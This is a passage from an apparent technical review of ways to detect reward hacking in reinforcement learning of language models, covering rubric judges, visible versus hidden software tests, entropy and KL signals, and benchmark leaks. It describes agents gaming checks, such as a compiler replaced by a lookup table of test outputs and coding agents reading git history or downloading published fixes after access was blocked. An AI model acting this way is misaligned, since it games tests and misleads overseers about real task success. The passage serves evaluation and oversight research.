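|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 200 | 36.5 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 37.9 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
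| 450 | 36.0 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

With the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then fell. The paper reports the loss as 25% of the earlier gain, but its figures show a loss of 1.5 points after a gain of 7.8, or 19%. The final policy still scored well above the starting model on both measures. It had learned something but also overoptimised, and comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed the overoptimisation. The loss is small, and the researchers trained only one run per setting.

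### A check that needs no second judge

Running three large models on every criterion is expensive, so the same researchers propose a cheaper measure, the *self-internalization gap*. For each test question, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers. They then calculate how probable the policy finds these answers without the rubric and with it:

Δ = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric)], per token.

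Δ is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy's unaided answers become more like those it gives when shown the rubric. The aided answers are a good target because the panel scored them at 75–83% in the medical run with the weak judge, about twice the policy's best unaided score.

Within each of the four main runs, the correlation between Δ and the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run. Across three policy sizes in medicine, stopping at the peak of Δ would have given a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45–1.81% below for stopping at the peak of the training reward. Both losses are small, so the advantage of using Δ in these runs was modest.

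The measure uses the policy's own reading of the rubric, which the training judge's verdicts do not contain. But if the policy misreads a criterion in the same way as the judge, its unaided answers can converge on a wrong target and Δ will still improve. The evidence that Δ tracks quality also comes from the panel, so the panel's errors affect it too. Δ indicates when learning has stalled but cannot identify which credits are undeserved.

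### Flaws in the rubric itself

All the scores so far measure answers against the training rubric or another rubric. To test that standard, the researchers took the medical run with the strong judge and asked the same three panel models to compare answers from the starting model and the final policy without a rubric. The panel preferred the starting model on 78.4% of questions, whereas it had preferred the final policy on 85.8% when using the rubric.

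On a 1-to-7 scale, the rubric-free judges rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Its overall rating fell by 1.02. The design of the rubrics probably explains this. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a particular fact or a safety warning, and under 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults, so a policy can score well by adding material. In terms of exploit transfer, f is close to 1 for flaws in the rubric when the second judge uses the same rubric, however capable that judge is.

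We can be less certain about how bad the trained answers were. The rubric-free judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate long lists with several errors below shorter accurate answers. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it biases the judges against what the policy had learned to do. The effect was much weaker on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24 and the judges preferred the starting model on about 57% of the questions where both versions of the panel picked a winner. No human experts compared the two sets of answers, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the two standards conflict than of which one is right.

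### Visible and hidden tests for software

Programming allows a comparison without AI judges. *SpecBench* defines its "reward hacking gap" as the pass rate on visible tests of single features minus the pass rate on hidden tests that combine them. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. A search program repeatedly asks an agent for revisions and, in most configurations, favours versions with higher scores on the visible tests. The agent's weights do not change, so the optimisation resembles best-of-n sampling more than training.

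The largest gaps grew with project size. The 90th percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, although size accounted for only a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). In one case, an agent asked to write a C compiler used an existing compiler to compute the visible test programs' outputs in advance and stored them in a 2,900-line lookup table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search program discarded it in favor of the lookup table.

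A gap of 97 points between tests of the same features is hard to explain without an exploit, and inspecting the code confirmed one. But deliberate exploits were rare. Gaps more often came from features that worked separately but failed together. One database with no deliberate exploit passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points, because its code for grouping results could not handle columns from joined tables.

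The measure can also be positive for a program that nobody optimised against the visible tests. *SpecBench* evaluated a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built, under human supervision, against a different and much larger test suite. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the 14.5-point gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, and the suite used to develop it had never included such programs. The gap reflects a real defect, but it cannot be the result of gaming the visible tests, because they played no part in the compiler's development.

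Small gaps can mislead in the opposite direction. Some compilers in the benchmark had a gap of zero because they did not work at all, so a gap is informative only alongside both scores.

### Overfitting as a false alarm

The most common innocent cause of a lag is *overfitting*, in which a model does better on the problems it trained on than on new ones. A training reward and a held-out score can differ both in the problems they cover and in how they grade answers. To separate these effects, a developer can use both evaluators to grade answers to both sets of problems. The scores in this invented example are percentages.

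| | Training problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Training verifier | 70 | 62 |
| Independent evaluator | 57 | 50 |

The usual comparison, between 70 and 50, shows a gap of 20 points. Eight of those points appear when the verifier stays the same and the problems change, so they reflect overfitting or a harder set of new problems. The other 12 appear when two evaluators grade the same answers to new problems, and only these can indicate an exploitable verifier. The panel comparison in the rubric study is persuasive partly because it also compares evaluators on the same answers.

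Even the 12 points should be compared with the starting model's gap, as Wahi suggests. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which programming tests accepted some wrong programs. This raised the training reward by 8.37 points but left held-out accuracy practically unchanged. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps, so the flaw inflated the training reward without the policy learning to seek it out.

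A policy can also look like it gamed its reward when the two scores measure different things. *SpecBench* includes as an appendix an earlier study by the same team, which asked agents to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The study counted an attempt as hacking if the program ran faster alone but did not speed up the training of a whole model, and 73.8% of attempts met this definition. These attempts included real exploits, but also honest improvements that were too narrow to matter. A program can be genuinely faster without speeding up training, for example if it accounts for little of the total running time.

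### The co-saturation test

Ghosh and colleagues turn the comparison into a numerical test. Their rule, that training and held-out reward should approach their plateaus at the same rate, rests on two quantities. The first is a normalised progress curve,

u(t) = (R(t) − R₀) / (R∞ − R₀),

where R(t) is the reward at step t, and R₀ and R∞ are the starting value and plateau of a smooth curve fitted to it. Plotting u for the held-out reward against u for the training reward should give a diagonal line. A curve below the diagonal means that held-out progress lags, which the authors interpret as a deficit caused by hacking.

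The second quantity compares rates. If a reward approaches its plateau exponentially, −log(R∞ − R(t)) rises in a straight line whose slope λ is the rate of approach. The test estimates this slope within a moving window for both rewards and takes the ratio

ρ(t) = λ(held-out) / |λ(training)|.

A value near 1 counts as healthy and a value near 0 as a sign of hacking.

The researchers trained three models with groups of 4 and of 16 answers per question. With groups of 4, both quantities flagged two of the models, Nemotron-Mini-4B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, but the paper shows no exploit in either case. Both rewards used the same check of the final answer, so the comparison is between the two cells in the top row of the table above. Overfitting on the training problems affects this comparison as readily as anything else does. The researchers attribute the better agreement with groups of 16 to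 less noise in the training updates, an explanation that does not involve a loophole.

Results on other benchmarks are evidence against the alarm. On GSM-Plus, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, the flagged DeepSeek model solved 40.3% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 25.6% for the starting model and 30.8% for the unflagged version. The flagged model was not better overall, since the unflagged version did better on several other benchmarks. But by the paper's definition, hacking exploits features of the training signal that do not transfer, and the flagged model's gains transferred well.

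The test also depends heavily on the fitted plateau, because it takes R₀ and R∞ from fits to the held-out curves. With groups of 4, these fits were poor, with R² of about 0.55 to 0.69. The paper calls this a "logging artifact", because held-out scores were recorded only every 100 steps, which gave too few points for a reliable fit. Suppose a held-out score climbs from 40 towards a true plateau of 60 and has reached 55. Its true progress is 75%. If the fit wrongly puts the plateau at 70, the calculated progress is 50%, and the estimated rate is (60 − 55)/(70 − 55), or one third, of the true rate. A healthy run would then fall below the diagonal and have a ρ of about 0.33.

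Rescaling each curve to its own plateau can hide a held-out score that rises too little or even falls. If the score drops from 50 to a plateau of 40, R∞ − R₀ is negative, but u still goes from 0 to 1. A run whose held-out score declines at the same pace as its training reward rises would lie exactly on the diagonal. (The formula for ρ would be undefined here because it would require the logarithm of a negative number.) Plotting the raw scores would reveal the decline. As it stands, the test measures how closely two learning curves match in timing, so the flagged runs are not evidence of reward hacking.

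### What makes a score independent

An independent score must not share the training verifier's flaws, but AI judges often fail on the same outputs as one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine AI judges erred together on 1,000 items. The average correlation between the errors of two judges was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes,

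k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation. For nine judges the result is 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

Choosing judges from different companies does not reliably make their errors more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences. The correlation between Gemini models was about the same, at 0.40. Two judges that each err on 10% of items would both be wrong on 1% of items if their errors were independent, but on about 4.8% with a correlation of 0.42. If the errors of the three panel members in the rubric study were this correlated, the panel would be equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes.

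*Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that mixing leading models with weaker open ones as judges adds independent evidence, because models from different groups share fewer errors than models from the same group. Mixing does not always make the majority vote more accurate, because the weaker judges make more mistakes. Statistical corrections for shared errors have had limited success. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, they closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

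For detecting gaming, the errors that judges share with the training verifier matter more than the errors they share with each other. Correlations measured on ordinary answers are only a rough guide to the errors shared with the verifier, because a trained policy concentrates on answers that the verifier scores highly. Gupta and Joshi report an extreme case in which policies trained against reasoning models as judges also learned to fool the "gold" judge meant to measure their true quality. The policies' outputs reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing benchmark. Both scores rose together, so only someone who distrusted the gold judge would have found the problem.

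Campbell and Fiske's preference for different methods applies to the choice of a second evaluation. If the training verifier only reads a program's code, a developer can run the program on realistic inputs, and if the verifier is an AI judge, the developer can ask human experts. Developers can also estimate exploit transfer directly by collecting wrong outputs that the training verifier accepted late in training and checking how many the second evaluation accepts. Each output needs a trustworthy label, but carefully examining a few hundred may be enough, which would be far less expensive than scoring a whole run to that standard.

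An independent score also becomes less independent as a team uses it to make choices. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n sampling overoptimised a proxy by selecting outputs, without any training. A team that tries many training recipes and keeps the one with the best independent score is selecting in the same way, though usually from far fewer candidates. Part of the winning score will be luck or shared error, so the team needs another evaluation that it did not use to choose the recipe or the checkpoint.

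## Response length, entropy, KL divergence and other indirect signs

A trustworthy independent score is hard to obtain, while almost any training program can log answer length, entropy and KL divergence at every step. None of the three indicates whether an answer is right. They can reveal gaming only if it changes them in a characteristic way that learning the task does not.

### Response length

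Growing length became a warning sign because padding easily raises many learned rewards. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work in which policies reliably wrote longer answers to exploit simple reward heuristics. It recommends tracking length to catch known weaknesses of this kind, but compares chasing such features one at a time to whack-a-mole.

Length exposed a flawed reward in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026). In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and a teacher model's scores serve as the reward. The researchers sorted the untrained student's answers into ten groups by the advantage the teacher gave them. In one student-teacher pairing, the groups with higher advantages contained more correct answers and no severe repetition. In another, a few very long, mechanically repetitive answers received high advantages,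 and training made such answers common until the student collapsed. When the researchers excluded these answers from the updates, the student recovered.

But harmless changes to training can also lengthen answers. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) added a term that rewards entropy, and the answers became somewhat longer. The paper tentatively suggests that this happened because a less certain model tends to keep writing.

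Length can also collapse. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model to read two research ideas and predict which had done better on a given benchmark. A correct prediction earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model also gained or lost half a point for each of two format requirements, a marked reasoning section and a labelled answer. Near step 24,000, the outputs suddenly grew much longer and the reward dropped. The outputs then shrank to nine tokens, only what the model needed for the prediction and the format points, with no reasoning, and the reward recovered to its earlier level.

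Mule and colleagues call this a clear case of reward hacking, and part of it meets the causal definition. A check for real reasoning would have turned a gain of half a point into a loss of half a point, so 1 of the 4 points available depended on the loophole. The other 3 depended on predicting correctly. The policy chose the better idea in 72.7% of test pairs. A pair counted only if the answer was right in both orders of presentation, so guessing would score 25%. A second policy, first fine-tuned on examples of reasoning, kept writing coherent explanations and scored 71.4%.

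Both policies also scored higher when the better idea had the longer description, a bias that was not visible in their response lengths. The policy that had stopped reasoning scored 78.7% in those cases and 66.3% when the better idea had the shorter description. The policy with coherent explanations scored 77.4% and 64.7%. If this gap reflects a shortcut, both policies used it about equally.

Mule and colleagues tried to restore the reasoning by penalising answers under 600 characters and strengthening the KL penalty. The model instead repeated three or four sentences before its prediction. Length returned to a normal range only because the reward now penalised short answers, so it was no longer evidence of reasoning. Padding can also keep word counts normal when the reward sets no minimum length, as in a case discussed later.

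### One shortcut with two different profiles

Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, came close to a controlled test of response length and entropy. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to find a list's longest increasing subsequence, which is the longest selection of numbers that rises from left to right. In the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, it is 335, 452, 606, with length 3. The model had to report both the selected rows and how many there were.

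Two policies earned reward for returning the right number of rows, whether or not they chose the right ones. The first earned 1 point for the number alone. Within a few updates it dropped its reasoning for terse answers, and its response length and entropy fell sharply. The second earned 0.9 for the number and 0.1 for a format that included a reasoning section. Its response length stayed close to the starting model's, and its entropy stayed higher than the first policy's. A developer watching these metrics would have worried about the first policy and approved the second.

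Yet the two policies reached similar accuracy. Both got the number right more consistently than the starting model but remained poor at identifying the rows. The reasoning in the second policy's answers seems to have contributed little. Almost all of its answers contained Python code, compared with 35% of the starting model's, but it did not work through the code to reach its answers.

Alam and Rastogi then used a random forest, a standard prediction algorithm, to predict each policy's reported number from simple features of the input list, such as its length, range and longest unbroken rise. They scored the predictions by R² on lists the algorithm had not seen. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The table also covers two policies that earned reward for the rows themselves.

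| Policy | R² | Average error in predicting its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.002 | 2.75 |
| Rewarded for the number only | 0.741 | 0.27 |
| Rewarded for the number and format | 0.867 | 0.21 |
| Rewarded for the exact rows | 0.781 | 0.29 |
| Rewarded for the rows, with partial credit | 0.841 | 0.23 |

The researchers conclude that training amplified rules of thumb. Their comparison does show that the policy with the healthier profile was at least as predictable as the one that collapsed. But a high R² alone does not prove that a policy used a shortcut, because some of the features are the results of approximate algorithms for the same problem and would predict correct answers well too. The policies rewarded for rows were about as predictable as the others, although their most common answer identified exactly the right rows 40–42% of the time, up from about 8%.

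The first two policies often reported the right number of rows but not the right rows, which is better evidence of a shortcut. If the task is to find the subsequence, a reward that checks only the number has a loophole, and both policies used it. Length and entropy collapsed in only one of them, although the other could also get nine-tenths of its reward through the loophole. The study covers one main model and short lists, but one clear case is enough to show that normal length and entropy do not rule out a shortcut.

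### Entropy

If one exploit earns full reward every time, training makes it more probable until the policy produces little else, and entropy falls. But the same happens with any answer that earns reward. *What Broke & Why* describes a feedback loop in which reinforcing successful answers concentrates the policy, which reduces exploration and concentrates it further. In one run, a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The collection attributes this to lost exploration, not gaming.

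A similar fall accompanies successful training. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that performance rose as entropy decreased when a model trained on automatically checked answers, and cites an empirical formula from Cui and colleagues,

R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. Performance under this formula reaches its ceiling, b − a, when entropy reaches zero. Suppose the formula held for the search agent. The fall from 0.188 to 0.070 would then correspond to an improvement of 0.134a, or 65% of all the improvement still available at the start. The same curve could therefore describe a policy that is learning well or one that has stopped exploring too early.

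Low entropy can also harm a policy that isn't gaming its reward. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared two strengths of a term that counteracts falling entropy, and the stronger setting prevented entropy collapse more effectively and gave better test accuracy. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, plain GRPO lost most of its entropy after about 175 steps, and its test score levelled off at around the same time. A policy that settles too soon on one way of answering can show rising training reward, stalled held-out performance and collapsed entropy, which a developer might mistake for signs of an exploit.

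*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy does not reliably track performance on most benchmarks, because the correlation depends heavily on the task. It also found that models with more severe entropy collapse tended to be worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. Falling entropy is therefore a reason to distrust a model's confidence, whether or not the model games its reward.

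Ghosh and colleagues call KL divergence ambiguous on its own, so they read it together with entropy. They interpret rising divergence with stable entropy as a harmless shift, and rising divergence with falling entropy as the policy concentrating on a few answers. They consider concentration most worrying when it comes before the reward levels off. In all their runs, entropy fell and divergence rose, so the direction of these changes could not separate good runs from bad ones. Only their size and timing differed. The study aimed to find out when a simplified model of training stops being accurate, not whether a policy uses a loophole.

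The spread of rewards within a group is similarly ambiguous. With pass/fail rewards and a pass rate of p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.50 when half the answers pass and 0.22 when 95% pass. A shrinking spread therefore shows that the verifier accepts nearly all answers or almost none, but not whether the accepted answers are correct.

Ghosh and colleagues also logged the size of the training updates and how far the policy moved between refreshes of the copy that generates its answers. Both stayed bounded in every run, including those their test flagged as reward hacking. These measurements can help detect numerical instability in training, but there is no reason to expect an exploit that earns steady reward to cause it.

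### KL divergence as a budget

A learned reward is most reliable on outputs like those it was trained on. A large divergence suggests that the policy has reached outputs on which the reward may be wrong, so many recipes penalise divergence. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured supports this concern.

The divergence adds up all changes in probability, whatever their content. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that a policy can therefore exploit a cheap feature, such as a flattering tone, with little effect on the total. Suppose that 1% of the starting model's answers use some exploit and training raises this to 50%, with no other change. The divergence per answer is

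0.5·ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.99) ≈ 1.6 nats,

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence when it uses natural logarithms. For answers of 220 tokens, this is about 0.007 per token. The three-billion-parameter model whose training log appears earlier had answers of about that length and values between 0.004 and 0.022. An exploit in half of all answers could fit within the divergence of an ordinary run.

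A policy that learns to solve problems by a method the starting model rarely used must move far from that model, so a large KL divergence is not specific to gaming either.

### When a tiny divergence allows a huge reward

KL divergence can be even less informative when the reward has no upper limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence and no real improvement.

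The result depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0.

1. Write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error in the reward. Assume that X is heavy-tailed and V is not, which makes U heavy-tailed as well. For convenience, let the starting model's average U be zero.
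2. Choose a high threshold t, and let q be the probability that the starting model produces an output with a reward above t.
3. Construct a policy that produces those outputs with total probability c/t, for some constant c, and every other output slightly less often. Each of these outputs is worth more than t, so as t grows they raise the average reward by at least c.
4. The divergence of this policy from the starting model is at most about (c/t)·ln((c/t)/q).
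5. Now increase t. The factor c/t shrinks towards zero while the logarithm grows, because q gets smaller. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the product goes to zero.

Suppose c = 10. In the heavy-tailed case below, the starting model exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and in the light-tailed case with probability e^(−t). Neither distribution has an average of exactly zero, but only the change in the average matters.

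| Threshold t | New probability of outputs above t | KL with heavy tail | KL with light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

The average proxy reward rises by about 15 points in every heavy-tailed row and by about 10 in every light-tailed one. With a heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for this gain shrinks to almost nothing. In the last row, the policy behaves like the starting model 99.9% of the time and receives an enormous, mistaken reward for the remaining 0.1%.

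True quality hardly changes because V has a light tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy with a small divergence can only slightly raise the average of a light-tailed quantity. For the exponential distribution in the example, a divergence of 0.02 allows a gain of at most about 0.2 points. Reward can still increase a lot even though the small divergence prevents a large improvement in quality.

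KL regularisation does protect quality when X and V are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. Gradually weakening the penalty then lets the best policy's true quality rise without limit. The independent, normally distributed noise discussed earlier is one such case.

Independence is a demanding condition. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution and the reward makes errors only on outputs of middling quality, between −1 and 1. Those errors have a standard deviation of 2, so almost all very high scores come from large errors on middling outputs rather than from exceptional quality, even though the errors are not heavy-tailed.

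The researchers also examined two open reward models. The scores were close to normally distributed in most samples, but one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They then searched for inputs with extreme rewards. If a policy used the highest-scoring input they found in 1% of its answers, its KL divergence would be about 13 nats and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. They found nothing in these models that resembled the dangerous case, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it cannot exclude rarer and larger errors.

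Heavy tails would therefore not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, at least if their reward models were similar. Kwa and colleagues suggest instead that errors and quality were not independent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines whether further optimisation is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, dropped the independence assumption and concluded that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. This is hard to reconcile with Kwa and colleagues' explanation, though the two papers use different formal settings.

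The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. It also doesn't apply to bounded rewards, which include the pass/fail checks in most of the programming and mathematics examples so far. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in pass rate on these checks to √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.02 per answer allows a change of at most 10 percentage points since the start of training. If the pass rate rises by 5 points with that divergence, the gain could come from learning or gaming, and KL divergence can't distinguish between them.

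### Importance weights and effective sample size

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* examines whether a more detailed comparison of two policies can separate gaming from honest change. The study is exploratory and uses one small model, 156 possible secret words and a single random seed. In Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a hidden word. A green tile marks a letter in the right place, and a yellow tile marks a letter that belongs elsewhere in the word. The flawed proxy gave too much credit for yellow tiles, while the measure of true quality, called *graded truth*, gave more credit for faster solutions.

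Seven attempts to train a lasting reward hacker with GRPO failed. In one, the average game lengthened to the full six turns partway through training as the policy collected extra tile rewards, but the behaviour was gone by the final checkpoint. So the author made the hackers by training the model to imitate a scripted player that collected yellow tiles.

| Policy | Games solved | Graded truth | Proxy reward |
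|---|---|---|---|
| Common starting model | 0.530 | 0.245 | 0.390 |
| Strongest hacker | 0.645 | 0.207 | 0.527 |

The hacker solved more games but took longer over them, so a developer who tracked only the share of solved games would have recorded an improvement. The study then tested whether logs from a faithful policy could reveal the problem without new games. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates a new policy's score from an old policy's games by giving each game a weight w, the new policy's probability of the moves in that game divided by the old policy's. The *effective sample size*, as a share of n logged games, is usually

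(Σw)² / (n·Σw²).

The effective sample size, as a fraction of the number of logged games, is 1 when all importance weights are equal and close to 0 when a few games dominate. With many logged games, this fraction cannot exceed about e^(−KL), where KL is the evaluated policy's divergence per game from the policy that produced the logs. A large divergence is therefore enough to make the fraction low, whether or not the policy gamed its reward.

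The effective sample size, computed from 2,000 logged games, was 0.00 for all three reward-hacking policies that the study evaluated this way. It was 0.64 for a policy that had drifted harmlessly and 0.12 for one that had become worse at both the proxy and the game. But it was only 0.03 for the best honest improver, whose graded truth had risen to 0.527. That policy had moved far from the logged behaviour in learning to play much better.

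Another policy with a value of 0.00 at first qualified as a hacker, but the author withdrew the label when repeat runs showed no change in graded truth. The label may still fit under the causal definition, because the policy earned much more proxy reward without playing better by the graded measure. This policy is therefore weaker evidence against the sign than the honest improver is.

The study compared the policy that hacked its reward most strongly with an honest policy whose weights had a similar variance, in order to separate gaming from distance. It tested six diagnostics calculated from the weights. A diagnostic counted as specific to hacking if it followed the estimated gap between proxy and true reward more closely than it followed the variance, by a margin fixed in advance. None of the six met this criterion, though the effective sample size came closest, with an absolute correlation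 of 0.44 when it needed 0.50.

This negative result is uncertain. Four of the diagnostics separated the two policies in the expected direction, some perfectly, and the estimated gap relied on the same unstable weights that the study had judged unreliable. The study found no specific sign of hacking, but one may still exist.

A simpler measure looked more promising: how often each policy chose words to which the logging policy gave almost no probability. The share was at most 0.05 for honest policies, 0.12 for the policy that had become worse, and 0.15 to 0.16 for the hackers. But these hackers had learned from a scripted player with unusual preferences. GRPO reinforces answers that the policy already produces, so an exploit that emerges in training may use far fewer improbable words. The study did not test a hacker that used only plausible words, or an honest policy with unusual preferences.

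Other researchers use the reward model's internals to look for unusual answers. For example, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses outliers in the reward model's internal representation.

Length, entropy, divergence and importance weights mostly measure how much a policy changed, because none of them depends on whether an output does the task. They are more useful for choosing which outputs to read. In the run by Mule and colleagues, the sudden jump in length near step 24,000 would have led a developer to the right checkpoints, and a nine-token answer is quick to read.

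## Kinds of gaming that aggregate metrics do not show

A policy can earn part of its reward through a loophole while every metric in its profile looks normal. This can happen for at least seven reasons, which call for different checks, and several can apply to the same exploit. For example, an agent that copies a published bug fix may find the same fix available in the test environment, and because the copied code is correct, no test will reject it.

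### The evaluation shares the training flaw

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model reviewed commercial contracts and another repeatedly rewrote the first model's instructions to raise its scores. The scoring program compared the first model's verdict on each clause, and its quotation from the clause, directly with human reviewers' labels. An AI judge decided whether the model's explanation matched the reviewer's.

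The judge gave too much weight to certain standard terms. The revision mentioned earlier added an instruction to wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of these terms, which raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% without improving precision. The pass rate would probably have risen similarly on new contracts graded by the same judge, because the boilerplate works on any contract. The problem was visible in the precision score because that score relied on human labels rather than the judge.

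The exact size of the jump is uncertain. The compliance suites, which scored explanations this way, had at most 19 cases each, but a single set of cases would need at least 65 to produce both percentages. The figures must either combine several suites or come from different numbers of explanations. Because the model's weights stayed fixed, the case shows that a search can find a judge's weakness, but not how often reinforcement learning would.

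The shared flaw can also be in the code around a judge. In another of Wahi's experiments, a judge rated software from 1 to 5, and an optimiser rewrote the judge's instructions to bring the ratings closer to reference scores. One revision replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing ratings in the expected format, and the scoring program silently entered a 3 for each missing rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because the original judge had given too many 4s and 5s. The automatic selection step accepted the revision, and only a human audit caught it.

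### The loophole exists in both training and testing

Coding agents often learn to fix bugs in old snapshots of real software projects, most of which keep their version history in git. Unless the developers of the training environment delete the later versions, the agent can look up the published fix.

*Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a run in which a nine-billion-parameter model had this opportunity. At step 10, about 5% of rollouts used a git command that reached later versions of the project, and by step 200, 99% did. The behaviour raised mean reward by 0.30, on a scale where a solved task earns 1. A developer who looked only at the reward curve would have seen a large improvement.

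Whether a test score reveals the problem depends on whether the test environment has the same leak. *Arctic-SWE* found that SWE-bench Verified no longer includes later versions of the code and that the harder SWE-bench Pro still does. But *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models exploited leaked solutions both in training and in evaluations on SWE-bench Verified. Older copies of the benchmark may explain the difference, since *Arctic-SWE* mentions another team that used copies made before the repair. Two teams can therefore report scores on the same benchmark when only one used a repaired copy.

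*Arctic-SWE* also tested a larger model with and without access to the leaks in the git history and on the internet. With access, it passed 39 of 60 runs (65%), and 19 of those successes used a leak. In the sealed environment, it passed 50% of runs and used no leaks. Counting the 19 successes as failures would lower the first pass rate to 33%, which is below the sealed rate, so the model could probably have passed about half of those 19 runs without a leak. The best estimate of how much the leaks inflated the pass rate is therefore 15 percentage points (65% minus 50%), not 32. If the sealed test also had 60 runs, the standard error of that estimate is about 9 points.

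These leaks are common. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that in 519 of 2,698 tasks from one collection, the finished implementation was still on the project's main branch. *LEGO-RL* (2026) found that agents read git history at rates of 4.6% to 20.5% before its developers added defences. Agents may also switch to another route when one is closed. After the *Avalon-M1* team removed the later history from one set of tasks, agents fetched the project or its fix from the code-hosting site GitHub in 24 of 66 audited sessions. In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw agents download the source code with the package installer pip, so they blocked most network access as well as git.

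A model that cheats less can get a lower score. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing runs for evidence of deliberate exploitation. On SWE-bench Pro, they confirmed it in at least one passing run on 36 of 49 tasks for Claude Fable 5, and on 4 of 36 for its successor, Fable 5.1. The newer model passed 13 fewer tasks, but Fable 5 had exploited a loophole on 12 of those 13. Pass rates alone would have made the newer model look worse. However, they did not equalise access to git history and the network, so the models may have had different opportunities to cheat.

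### Averages hide gaming on a few prompts

*LEGO-RL* also reports that agents downloaded the published fix at a rate of 1.9%. If this is a share of rollouts, the exploit could have added at most 1.9 percentage points to the pass rate. With a batch of 128 independent rollouts and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error of the average is about 4.4 points, so an exploit this rare would not stand out from the noise in the reward curve.

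*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) looked for reward hacking that averages can hide. The study trained small models, about the size of GPT-2, on conversational prompts with a learned reward model. For each of 64 prompts, it compared the answers from successive checkpoints. It labelled a change "reward hacking" if the reward model's score rose while an AI judge's 1-to-10 rating fell. In 3 of 12 settings, some individual prompts showed reward hacking even though the checkpoint averages did not.

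But two noisy scores often move in opposite directions even when training has no effect. In that case, the opposite result, in which the reward falls and the rating rises, should be about as common as the supposed hacking. Abahana's counts are close to this pattern. The first three rows below are for PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to GRPO, without a KL penalty.

| Setting | Reward up, rating down | Reward down, rating up |
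|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | 37 | 30 |
| Small penalty for uncertain rewards | 29 | 28 |
| Larger penalty for uncertain rewards | 28 | 27 |
| The three settings where averages showed no hacking | 32 | 32 |
| All settings | 127 | 122 |

If each of these changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 37 to 30 would occur about 46% of the time. In the three settings that supposedly show what averages miss, the two counts are equal. When Abahana counted only changes larger than 0.1, the totals were also nearly equal, at 105 and 101.

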